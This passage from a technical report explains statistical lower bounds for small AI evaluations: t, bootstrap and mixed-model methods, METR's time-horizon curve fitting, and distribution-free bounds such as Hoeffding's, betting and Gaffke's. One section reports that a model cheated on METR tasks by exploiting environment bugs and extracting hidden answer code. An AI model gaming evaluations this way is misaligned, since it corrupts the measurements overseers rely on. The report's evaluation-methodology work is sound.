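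For most AI evaluations, the exact bound is the better starting point because it needs no prior that others might dispute. Conservative Bayesian inference is worth the extra work when a developer has strong evidence from outside the test but cannot run as many tests as the exact bound requires. The developer should then report both results, so that readers can see how much of the claim depends on the prior.

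## Graded scores: bounds from fitted distributions, models and resampling

Many AI evaluations use graded scores, such as a mark from 1 to 5 or the share of key facts that a summary includes, instead of a pass or fail. Two systems can then have the same average score but very different distributions, so an assessor who wants a bound on the average has to assume something about the distribution. The most common methods assume that the distribution has a convenient shape, or that the sample is similar enough to the population to stand in for it.

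Suppose an AI system summarises medical notes, and an assessor scores 20 of its summaries between 0 and 1. Eighteen score 0.95, and the other two, which each leave out a diagnosis, score 0.20. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.231. The developer wants a 95% lower bound on the average score over all the notes the system will summarise.

### Student's t bound and how it fails

The textbook method is Student's t, which gives the lower bound

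L = x̄ − t × s/√n

where x̄ is the average of the n scores and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier t comes from a standard table and is 1.729 for 20 scores. It is a little larger than the normal curve's 1.645 because s is itself only an estimate. For the 20 summaries, L is 0.786, a margin of about 0.09.

This bound has exactly 95% coverage if individual scores follow a normal distribution. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) explains that otherwise the bound relies on the sample average being close to normally distributed, which it becomes as the sample grows. A common rule of thumb is that 30 observations are enough, but the paper mentions a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, where the average of 80 observations is still visibly skewed.

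The 20 scores are far from a bell curve. A random sample can also miss rare low scores entirely, as in the earlier example of 50 tests. A bound based only on the spread of the scores then has no margin.

With 20 scores, the lower t bound can exceed the true average far more often than the intended 5% of the time. If 5% of notes score 0 and the rest score 0.95, the true average is 0.9025. A sample of 20 contains no zeros 36% of the time (0.95^20 = 0.358), and the t bound is then 0.95. With the customary 30 scores, the error rate is still 21%. It falls only to 19% with 60 scores and 12% with 100, because at these sizes the bound can be too high even when the sample contains one or two zeros.

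The developer cannot detect this problem by examining the scores. Twenty scores of 0.95 could come from a system that always scores 0.95 or from one that scores 0 on one note in twenty. A histogram, a test for normality or any other calculation on those 20 numbers gives the same result in both cases. Checking can make things worse, because a developer who uses the t method only when the scores show no sign of a problem will use it on the samples that happen to contain no failures.

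Extra information has to come from outside the sample, such as from a larger test of an earlier version, a search for notes that the system handles badly, or the fact that no score can be below 0. The next section covers bounds that use only the last of these. For these 20 scores, those bounds are considerably lower than 0.786. Most of the usual repairs to the t method replace one assumption about the distribution's shape with another instead of adding information.

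### Transforms and fitted distributions

Scores near the top of a scale have little room above them and a lot below, so a symmetric margin does not suit them. The logit transform, ln(x/(1 − x)), maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. The assessor takes the logit of the average score x̄, computes a t bound on that scale and converts the result back. The standard error on the logit scale is approximately the original standard error divided by x̄(1 − x̄).

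For the 20 summaries, the average score of 0.875 has a logit of 1.946, with a standard error of 0.472. The bound on the logit scale is 1.946 − 1.729 × 0.472 = 1.130, which converts back to 0.756. The transform widens the margin from 0.089 to 0.119. This method assumes that the logit of the sample average is roughly normal. Near the end of a scale, that is often a better approximation than treating the average itself as normal.

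To bound the mean score, the assessor needs to average the scores before transforming them. If they instead take the logit of each score, average the logits and convert back, the estimate is 0.925 and the lower bound is 0.880, which is above the sample average of 0.875. This calculation bounds a different quantity, in which the two bad summaries count for less. Taking logits of individual scores also fails if any score is exactly 0 or 1.

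Another approach is to choose a family of distributions, estimate its parameters from the data and derive the bound from the fitted curve. The beta distribution is the natural candidate for scores between 0 and 1. The one with the same mean and variance as the 20 scores is roughly Beta(0.92, 0.13). Under this curve, about two thirds of summaries would score above 0.95 and more than half above 0.99, but none of the 20 did. The curve therefore describes the system poorly, even though it matches the mean and variance of the scores.

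For quantities without an upper limit, such as costs or completion times, analysts often use the lognormal distribution, which assumes that the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. Its mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. Because σ² appears in the exponent, the estimated mean depends strongly on how well the lognormal describes the tail. A developer could fit a lognormal to the shortfall from a perfect score, which is 0.05 for eighteen summaries and 0.80 for two. A standard approximation for lognormal means then gives a lower bound of 0.863 on the average score, a margin of barely one point.

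That margin is far too small. Under the fitted lognormal curve, a shortfall of 0.80 or more should occur about once in 600 summaries, but it occurred twice in 20, so the developer can tell that the lognormal family is wrong here. Twenty scores can rule out some families but cannot confirm any, so a fitted distribution is most useful when there is a separate reason to expect its shape, such as hundreds of earlier results from similar tasks.

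### Bootstrap bounds

Bootstrap methods use the sample in place of the population, so the assessor doesn't have to specify a distribution. The assessor draws 20 scores at random from the 20 results, with replacement, so some scores appear several times and others not at all. They average the drawn scores and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of these averages is an estimate of how much the average would vary across real repeated tests.

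The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, takes the 5th percentile of those averages as the lower bound. For the 20 summaries, this bound can be calculated exactly. A resample contains two low scores on average and five or more only 4.3% of the time, so the 5th percentile falls at four low scores, an average of 0.80. Here the percentile bootstrap is less cautious than the t bound it is meant to improve on.

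The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, adjusts which percentile to use. It makes one correction for resampled averages that are not centred on the observed average, and another for skew. With these scores it selects roughly the 1.5th percentile instead of the 5th and gives a bound of about 0.76. Because so many resamples have exactly the same average as the original data, the bound depends on how the software handles these ties when it computes the first correction. The 0.76 figure assumes it splits them evenly; otherwise the bound drops to 0.69.

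The studentized bootstrap computes a t statistic from each resample instead of only an average. The assessor divides the distance between the resample's average and 0.875 by the resample's standard error, then uses the distribution of these ratios in place of the t table. But about 12% of resamples contain no low score, so their standard error is zero and their ratio is infinite. Because that share exceeds 5%, the method gives no usable bound. A program that drops those resamples without warning reports a bound of 0.823.

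| Method | 95% lower bound for the 20 scores | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted lognormal | 0.863 | Shortfalls are lognormal |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.800 | The sample has the same mix of scores as the population |
| Student's t | 0.786 | The sample average is nearly normal |
| BCa bootstrap | about 0.76 | As for the percentile bootstrap, with corrections for bias and skew |
| t on the logit scale | 0.756 | The logit of the average is nearly normal |
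| Studentized bootstrap | none, or 0.823 | The t statistic varies between resamples as it does between samples |

If all 20 scores are 0.95, none of these methods gives any margin. Every bootstrap resample of those scores is the same, so the bootstrap cannot allow for a kind of failure that the sample missed. All the methods therefore have an error rate of at least 36% for the system that scores 0 on 5% of notes. Phan and colleagues report that Student's t and both the percentile and BCa bootstraps fall short of their stated coverage for some distributions.

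### Simulated coverage with 15 to 100 items

A method without a guarantee may still work well on the scores that AI evaluations usually produce. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this in the most detailed simulation so far for small evaluations. The simulation covered pass-or-fail results, continuous scores from 0 to 1, and Likert scores (ratings on a short scale, here 1 to 5).

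The pass-or-fail data had 12 true pass rates between 2% and 98%. The 14 distributions of continuous scores included flat, U-shaped and strongly skewed ones, and one in which 70% of scores are zero. The 13 Likert distributions included some with scores concentrated at the end of the scale and some with raters split between loving and hating the output. For each combination of distribution and sample size, Arawjo drew 2,000 samples and counted how often each method's two-sided 95% interval contained the true average. The table gives the average coverage, with the worst single combination in brackets.

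| Method | Pass or fail | Continuous | Likert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% (90.8%) | – | – |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 97.6% (95.0%) | – | – |
| Student's t | 83.7% (16.6%) | 91.4% (37.6%) | 94.7% (92.7%) |
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% (16.6%) | 90.7% (37.4%) | 93.5% (83.4%) |
| BCa bootstrap | 82.4% (16.6%) | 91.8% (34.5%) | 93.5% (80.9%) |
| Studentized bootstrap | 74.5% (16.6%) | 91.8% (32.7%) | 95.6% (89.2%) |
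| Beta | – | 93.5% (84.0%) | 94.1% (91.3%) |
| Logit-t | – | 95.1% (90.4%) | 95.6% (93.8%) |
| Normal-inverse-gamma | – | 96.1% (90.8%) | 94.5% (89.8%) |

The coverage figures for pass-or-fail data are very low because a bootstrap, like the normal approximation, gives a zero-width interval when every test passes. A system with a true pass rate of 98% passes 15 tests out of 15 about 74% of the time, so the bootstrap's coverage there cannot exceed 26%. The exact interval's coverage never fell below 95%, as guaranteed, but Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval, which is narrower.

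For graded scores, Arawjo recommends the logit-t interval. Its coverage stayed close to 95% at every sample size from 15 to 100, whereas the ordinary t interval covered only 87.9% at 15 items with continuous scores. It also did well on the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. When the interval has zero width, Arawjo's version switches to the exact binomial interval.

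The normal-inverse-gamma method, a Bayesian method, performed about as well on continuous scores. It treats scores as normally distributed with unknown mean and variance, and starts from a weak prior centred on 0.5. With the prior that Arawjo specifies, it gives a lower bound of 0.774 for the 20 summaries. For 20 scores of 0.95, it gives 0.892, which is below the true average of 0.9025 for the system with 5% zeros. This margin comes from the prior, because the 20 identical scores provide none. It is too small if 10% of notes score 0, because the true average is then 0.855 and the same sample still leads to a false claim.

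Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results, treating the average over the full benchmark as the truth. The methods did better on these samples. Percentile bootstrap intervals covered the truth 91.0% of the time for pass-or-fail results, compared with 95.8% for Wilson intervals, and 93.8% of the time for continuous scores, compared with 96.1% for logit-t intervals. Arawjo could not find suitable large benchmarks with Likert scores, so this test did not include them. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and the accompanying software, evalstats, reports no statistics with fewer than 15.

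The choice of method changes somewhat when a developer compares two systems on the same items, for example to claim that an update is no worse. Arawjo recommends logit-t for differences in continuous scores and the normal-inverse-gamma method for Likert scores. For pass-or-fail results, Arawjo prefers an interval that Bonett and Price proposed in 2012 to the Bayesian paired method that Bowyer and colleagues examined. Worst-case coverage was 91.7% for the Bonett and Price interval and 89.0% for the Bayesian method.

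Using logit-t for a safety claim requires some care. None of the 14 continuous shapes combines a tight cluster of good scores with a rare, severe failure, the pattern most likely to cause trouble. Switching to the exact interval helps when all the scores are identical, but not when they differ slightly. Suppose the good summaries score between 0.94 and 0.96 and 5% score 0. A sample that contains no zeros still has a small positive spread, so the switch does not occur and the bound is about 0.948, which brings the error rate back to at least 36%.

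The published coverage also combines misses in both directions, and the lower bound may account for more than half of them, as it may with the normal approximation for pass-or-fail results. Logit-t is a reasonable choice when earlier tests of similar systems have shown that severe failures are either absent or common enough to appear in the sample. Like every method here, it assumes the scores are correct, so scores from an AI judge first need the correction described later in the report.

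### Mixed models that pool questions and systems

The methods so far use only one system's scores. If several systems have answered the same questions, a statistical model can also use their results to account for which questions are hard. The US standards agency NIST proposes such a model in AI 800-3. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of that publication, first distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance over the wider population of similar questions.

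Benchmark accuracy is measured on a fixed set of questions, so it is uncertain only because the system may answer differently when asked again, while generalized accuracy also depends on which questions were chosen. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. A safety claim about future use is nearly always about generalized accuracy, so supporting it with the narrower benchmark interval would be misleading.

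NIST's proposed method is the generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM. In a simple version, the probability p that system j answers question i correctly satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = aⱼ + bᵢ

where aⱼ is the ability of the system and bᵢ is the easiness of the question. The model estimates a separate aⱼ for each system but treats the bᵢ as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If most systems fail a question, the model concludes that it is hard and treats one more failure on it as weak evidence against the system under test. Where there is little data on a question, the model pulls its estimated easiness towards the average.

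To get generalized accuracy, the analyst averages the success probability over the whole distribution of questions. Skipping this step can badly overstate performance. A system with a = 2.75 has a 94% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, but if τ is 2, its average success rate is only about 85%, because it loses more on the hard questions than it gains on the easy ones.

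NIST applied the approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the GLMM gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The GLMM also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, for example, a set of models scored about 83% on both a task about reading simple tables and a task about logical fallacies. On the table task, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more between questions. The pattern was reversed on the fallacies task. Repeating questions would therefore narrow the interval more for the fallacies task, while the table task would benefit more from new questions.

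The narrower intervals depend on assumptions that simple averaging does not need. The model above assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve and that a question which is hard for one system is equally hard for the others, apart from differences in overall ability. The second assumption is doubtful for a system with an unusual weakness. If every other system handles notes with handwritten corrections and the new one doesn't, the pooled estimates will rate those notes as easy, and it will take more data for the new system's estimated score to reflect the weakness.

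NIST notes that analysts also have some ways to check a GLMM's assumptions. They can generate artificial results from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. If the real results contain many more questions that a system always fails than the artificial ones, the assumed bell curve is wrong. Analysts can also plot the estimated difficulties to see whether they form two clusters, or fit the model without one subject area and see how well it predicts that area. Difficulty estimates can also expose faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned.

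These checks need plenty of data, and they don't cover types of question that the test left out. A developer with one system and 50 new private test items has no data from other systems to borrow unless they run some on the same items. That may be worthwhile, since running an existing model costs much less than writing new questions. The developer should still report the simple bound alongside the GLMM bound, so that readers can see how much the GLMM has reduced the margin.

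### METR's time horizons: a fitted curve with few long tasks

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, is a good example of what happens when a fitted curve extends beyond most of its data. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR runs each model about eight times on each of some 230 tasks, mostly in software, and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits the curve

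P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers as h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon only about 70 minutes.

Few of the tasks are long enough to estimate the curve precisely for such a model. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more after METR (2026) enlarged it in January. METR had timed people on only five of these, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours, and the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 implies a success rate of about 37% even at that length, so the data include no task length at which the model reliably fails.

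The resulting interval is very wide. Cotra (2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and says she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model cannot do to set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

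METR computes these intervals with a bootstrap that resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts. This accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but no resample can contain a task longer than the longest one METR has. Anyone claiming that a model's horizon is below some dangerous level needs the upper limit of the interval, but the upper limits of 55 and 66 hours are well outside the tested range and depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

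#### The March 2026 correction

In March, METR removed a mistaken penalty on β² from its curve fitting. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models (METR, 2026). The mistake had also made 80% horizons generally too low. For a claim about a hazard, the error was therefore on the safe side at 50% reliability and on the unsafe side at 80%.

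The same analysis shows that the corrected curve is still sensitive to Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very short tasks. The fitting method penalises unexpected failures heavily, so a failure that the curve gives a one-in-a-thousand chance carries ten times the penalty of one at even odds. These penalties make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR replaced all results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's results.

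METR also tried other curves, other sets of tasks and corrections for errors in the task lengths. It estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To estimate how this affects the horizon, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured the change and extrapolated back to zero noise.

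| Analysis for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The drop for private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out a public group of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. A handful of tasks can therefore change the headline figure by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the five tasks, and METR considers the results legitimate. METR stresses that the noise adjustment is very uncertain, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

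METR concludes that reasonable choices generally stay inside the existing interval. This is mostly true, but two of its alternative curves, with private tasks and the noise adjustment, give 5 h 9 min and 5 h 13 min, just below the interval's lower limit of 5.3 hours. More importantly, the interval is not designed to include uncertainty about the curve, so it may be too narrow to cover that uncertainty as well. A developer who relies on a fitted curve should choose it before seeing the results, then add an allowance based on how much the estimate changes under other reasonable curves. For Opus 4.6, the estimate changes by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% reliability and 2 at 80%.

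METR compared curves by leaving out one group of tasks at a time and testing how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. This suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model, and is a good reason to prefer the simpler curve. But the check covers only the task lengths in the suite, so it cannot show which curve is right beyond 30 hours.

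#### Cheating and later evaluations

The scoring rule can matter as much as the curve. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR reports that the model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and treats such attempts.

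Suppose a model makes 40 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 16 honest successes, 16 failures and 8 successes by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 60% if it counts as success. The tasks are therefore longer than the model's 50% horizon under the first rule, at the horizon under the second and shorter than it under the third. No confidence interval covers this difference, because it comes from a decision about what to measure. Counting the cheating as success is the cautious choice for a claim that a model is not dangerously capable, but it should count as failure for a claim that the model does useful work.

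Later evaluations still have too few hard tasks. For its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five tasks, including a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly. Five tasks can provide detailed evidence about what a model does, but they are far too few to support a margin from any method in this section. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizon in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In a January note for METR (2026), a main author on the original time-horizon work had already warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

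## Graded scores: bounds that assume only a known range

An assessor who cannot justify assuming a particular shape for the score distribution can still use the limits of the scoring scale. If scores run from 0 to 1 and are independent draws from the same distribution, knowing that no score can fall below 0 is enough to calculate a lower bound on the distribution's average. The bound keeps its stated coverage whatever the distribution's shape.

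The 20 medical summaries, 18 scoring 0.95 and two scoring 0.20, average 0.875, and Student's t gave a lower bound of 0.786. The older guaranteed bounds are much lower, and the best guaranteed bound now available is 0.718. Statisticians have known about that bound since 2005, but nobody proved it valid until July 2026.

### Costs, times and losses without a limit

Bounding the average score requires some limit on the scores. Bahadur and Savage showed in 1956 that if scores can be arbitrarily large, no method can give finite bounds on the average with any useful coverage for every distribution.

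Suppose, for example, that an AI agent costs about $10 per task in 20 tests, and some method gives an upper bound of $15 on the average cost. A second agent behaves identically, except that one task in 1,000 runs out of control and costs $10,000. Its true average is about $20. But 98% of the time, 20 tests of the second agent include no runaway task, so the method usually gives $15 for this agent too. A more cautious method might give $50, but a runaway cost of $100,000 would push the true average above that bound as well.

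Scores need a known limit only on the side that matters for the claim. Costs cannot fall below zero, so the assessor can compute a lower bound on the average cost even when no maximum is known. A buyer worried about overspending needs an upper bound, which requires a known maximum cost.

One remedy is to cap the metric. For example, the assessor records any cost above $100 as $100 and makes a claim about the average capped cost. If the system stops at a $100 spending limit, the capped average is the true average. Otherwise, the developer should also use the pass-or-fail methods to bound the share of tasks that exceed the cap. The plan has to specify the cap, because a developer who sets it after seeing the costs can choose one that hides the highest costs.

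Another option is to bound a quantile instead of the average. The largest of 29 independent costs is a 95% upper bound on the 90th percentile, because the chance that all 29 fall below that percentile is at most 0.9^29, or 4.7%. This holds for any distribution, but it doesn't limit the cost of the most expensive 10% of tasks.

The assessor can also assume a limit σ on the standard deviation, but this limit has to come from outside the sample. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality then gives an upper bound on the true average of x̄ + σ√(19/n) at 95% confidence. With a sample average of $10 over 20 tasks and a limit of $8, the bound is $17.80.

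### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, is the best-known guarantee for scores on a known range. For n independent scores between 0 and 1 with true average θ, the probability that the sample average x̄ exceeds θ by t or more is at most

exp(−2nt²)

The proof starts with a single score x, for which the expected value of exp(c(x − θ)) is at most exp(c²/8) for any positive number c. Multiplying over n independent scores gives a limit of exp(nc²/8) for the whole sample. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Applying it here gives a limit on the probability of a high sample average, and choosing c = 4t makes that limit as small as possible.

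Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to 0.05 and solving for t gives the 95% lower bound:

L = x̄ − √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 20 scores the margin is 0.274, so the bound for the summaries is 0.601. Any other 20 scores on this scale would have the same margin. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) point out in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* that Hoeffding's interval in effect assumes the largest possible variance, which occurs when half the scores are 0 and half are 1. That distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, more than twice the 0.231 of the 20 summary scores.

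### Why a variance-based bound does worse with 20 scores

Ignoring the observed spread seems wasteful. If the assessor knew that the true standard deviation was 0.231, an older result, Bernstein's inequality, would give a lower bound of about 0.65. But the assessor has only an estimate of the standard deviation, from the same 20 scores.

Maurer and Pontil proposed a bound in 2009 that allows for this. It spends half of the 5% error on the chance that the sample understates the variance, and the other half on the chance that the average is too high given the variance. The result is

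L = x̄ − s√(2 ln 40 / n) − 7 ln 40 / (3(n − 1))

where s is the sample standard deviation. For the summaries, the term containing s is 0.140, about half of Hoeffding's margin. The last term is 0.453, which brings the bound down to 0.28. This term does not depend on the scores at all. It is there because a small sample can easily miss the rare failures that make the true variance large.

The last term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, whereas Hoeffding's margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so Maurer and Pontil's bound gives a smaller margin once there are enough tests. If the standard deviation stays at 0.231, that takes about 210 tests. Even if all the scores are identical, it takes 52, so there is no reason to use the bound for a private test set of 20 to 50 items.

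### Anderson's band

Anderson's 1969 bound uses the whole set of scores instead of only their average and spread. For any value v, the assessor can calculate the share of the sample that scores v or less. The true share may be higher, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distribution gives a limit on how much higher. With 20 independent scores, there is at least a 95% chance that the true share is no more than 0.265 above the sample share for all values of v at once.

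The assessor then finds the distribution with the lowest average within this band by moving 26.5% of the total weight from the highest scores to 0. The highest scores are all 0.95, so the average falls by 0.265 × 0.95, or about 0.25, giving a bound of about 0.62.

Phan and colleagues note that Anderson's bound is never worse than Hoeffding's at ordinary confidence levels and is strictly better with three or more scores. For the summaries, it is better by only about two points, because its band covers the share at every value simultaneously, which is more than a claim about the average needs. For scores with this spread, Maurer and Pontil's bound becomes tighter than Anderson's at about 260 tests.

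### Betting against a candidate average

A more efficient approach is to test each possible value of the average separately. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, do this through an imaginary game. For a candidate average m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the scores will be higher than m. After each score x, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

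1 + λ(x − m)

where λ is the stake. The stake can be anything from 0 to 1/m, which keeps wealth from going negative even if a score is 0. If the true average is m, the game is fair and the gambler should not expect to gain. If the gambler becomes rich anyway, m was probably too low. For 95% confidence, the assessor rejects m once wealth reaches 20, which is 1/0.05.

With λ = 1, the 20 summaries give these results:

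| Candidate average m | Factor for a score of 0.95 | Factor for a score of 0.20 | Wealth after 20 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.35 | 0.60 | 80 |
| 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.55 | 34 |
| 0.68 | 1.27 | 0.52 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 14 |

Wealth falls as m rises, so the assessor can reject every value below about 0.68, which is therefore the lower bound. The proof that this works takes three steps:

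1. If the true average is m, each factor has an expected value of 1 + λ(m − m) = 1. The scores are independent, so the expected final wealth is also 1.
2. Wealth is never negative. By Markov's inequality, it therefore reaches 20 with a probability of at most 1/20.
3. The bound exceeds the true average only if the assessor rejects the true average, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The proof does not use the shape of the distribution. It also does not require the scores to be independent, as long as each score has the same expected value whatever the earlier scores were.

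Hoeffding's bound is a cautious bet of the same kind. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) shows that it corresponds to multiplying wealth by exp(λ(x − m) − λ²/8) after each score, with λ held constant. The exponent always subtracts λ²/8 to allow for the worst possible variance. The plain factor 1 + λ(x − m) has no such subtraction, which explains most of the improvement from 0.60 to 0.68.

### Choosing the stake

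In the first step of the proof, the expected factor is 1 only if the stake does not depend on the score it applies to. A developer who looks at the summaries and then sets a stake of 0 for the two bad ones would get a bound of 0.77, but the guarantee would no longer hold. Setting those stakes to 0 is the same as deleting the two failures from the test. The stake may depend on earlier scores, m and the number of tests, because these are known before the next score.

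The bound depends on the stake. A stake of 1.4 on every score would have given a bound of 0.70, and the developer could have chosen that stake in advance from a pilot test. Very high stakes are risky. At the maximum of 1/m, a single score of 0 reduces the gambler's wealth to zero, and no later score can restore it.

Work from 2026 allows one exception to the rule against looking. If the scores are independent, the assessor may look at all of them and then pick the most profitable stake for each m, provided that the same stake applies to every score and so cannot single out the failures. Choosing a separate stake for each score in hindsight remains invalid. *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026) proves an inequality, called SymPol, for averages of products of independent scores. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data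 is inadmissible*, use results from that paper to cover a stake chosen in hindsight. For the summaries, a common stake chosen this way gives 0.70 without a pilot test.

A gambler can also stop once wealth reaches 20 by staking 0 on the remaining scores, but the bound then depends on the order of the tests. If the two bad summaries come first, stopping makes no difference and the bound is 0.68. If they come last, the bound is 0.77, because wealth has already passed 20 for every m up to that value. Each result is valid if the order was fixed in advance, but not if the developer reshuffled the results until the failures landed at the end. The plan should specify the order or the method of randomising it.

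Voráček and Orabona build on the idea of stopping. Their STaR (sequential target-recalculating) algorithms set each stake from the number of scores left and the factor by which wealth still has to grow to reach its target. A gambler who is behind with few scores left bets aggressively, because missing the target with 15 units is no more useful than finishing with none. Voráček and Orabona prove that this change never makes Hoeffding's bound worse and sometimes improves it. In their experiments, the full algorithm gave tighter intervals than competing methods, including that of Phan and colleagues. They also prove that the width of its intervals approaches the best achievable rate as the number of tests grows.

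Shekhar and Ramdas show that, for large samples, betting gives intervals at least as narrow as those from Bernstein's inequality with a known variance, which are narrower than Maurer and Pontil's. They also derive a minimum width for any valid interval and show that betting intervals are at most twice that wide, apart from a small logarithmic term. This explains why betting does well in simulations, but a better bound may still be possible for small samples.

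### The bound of Phan and colleagues

Phan and colleagues used random weights to handle small samples. Suppose the assessor sorts the 20 scores. The assessor doesn't know what share of all the system's outputs would score below the lowest one, between each pair of neighbours, or above the highest. But if the distribution is continuous, those 21 shares are distributed like the lengths of the pieces of a line cut at 20 uniformly random points.

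The assessor can therefore simulate plausible shares by drawing random cuts. To be cautious, the assessor gives each share the lowest score it could have. The share below the lowest observed score gets 0, and the share between two neighbouring observed scores gets the lower one. Each draw gives one plausible, pessimistic average.

Phan and colleagues could not prove that the 5th percentile of these averages is a valid lower bound, so they added more caution. In their method, the assessor first fixes a rule for ranking possible samples from worse to better. For each random draw of shares, the assessor then finds the lowest average among all samples that rank at least as high as the observed one. The 5th percentile of these lowest averages is the bound. Its coverage is at least 95% for every sample size, every distribution on the range and every ranking rule. (The paper describes upper bounds,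 and a lower bound follows by reversing the scale.)

If the method ranks samples by Anderson's bound, the new bound is never worse than Anderson's. If it ranks samples by their average and every score is 0 or 1, the new bound is the exact Clopper-Pearson bound from the pass-or-fail case.

The simulations compared average bounds for three distributions, one flat and two skewed in opposite directions, using 10,000 samples of each size. The version based on Anderson's bound was tighter on average than the Hoeffding, Anderson, and Maurer and Pontil bounds for all three distributions, though only very slightly tighter than Anderson's for one direction of skew. A rule based on the squares of the scores was substantially tighter still. For a lower bound, the gains are larger when most scores are near the top of the scale with a tail of lower scores, as is usual for a capable AI system.

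The assessor has to solve a small optimisation problem for each random draw. With 50 scores and 10,000 draws, the whole calculation takes a few seconds.

### Gaffke's bound and its proof in 2026

The extra caution turned out to be unnecessary. Gaffke had proposed the simpler bound in 2005 as a statistical test and conjectured that it was valid. Learned-Miller and Thomas independently rediscovered it in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019). They found no violations in extensive simulations but could prove its coverage only for distributions with two possible scores, one of them at the end of the scale. In 2021, Phan and colleagues described Gaffke's bound as remarkably tight but still unproven.

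Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved the conjecture for any number of independent scores. To compute the lower bound, an assessor can follow these steps:

1. Add one extra score of 0 to the n observed scores.
2. Draw n + 1 random weights that sum to 1, by cutting a line at n random points.
3. Compute the weighted average of the n + 1 scores.
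4. Repeat many thousands of times and take the 5th percentile.

This resembles a bootstrap, but two differences matter for safety. The extra 0 represents failures the sample may have missed, and the random weights are smooth, so the average can vary even when the test contains few low scores. For the 20 summaries, the 5th percentile is 0.718. A claim about a hazard uses an extra score of 1 and the 95th percentile instead. If the assessor converted the summaries' scores into harm scores by subtracting each from 1, the upper bound would be 0.282, more than double the measured average of 0.125.

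The extra 0 is easiest to understand when all 20 scores are 0.95. The t and bootstrap methods then give no margin, whereas Gaffke's bound is 0.95 × 0.05^(1/20), or 0.818. A system that scores 0.95 on 86.1% of notes and 0 on the rest has this average, and it produces 20 scores of 0.95 in 5% of tests. Any method that gave a higher bound for this sample would be wrong in more than 5% of tests of a system slightly better than that one, so no valid method can improve on Gaffke's bound when a sample has no failures.

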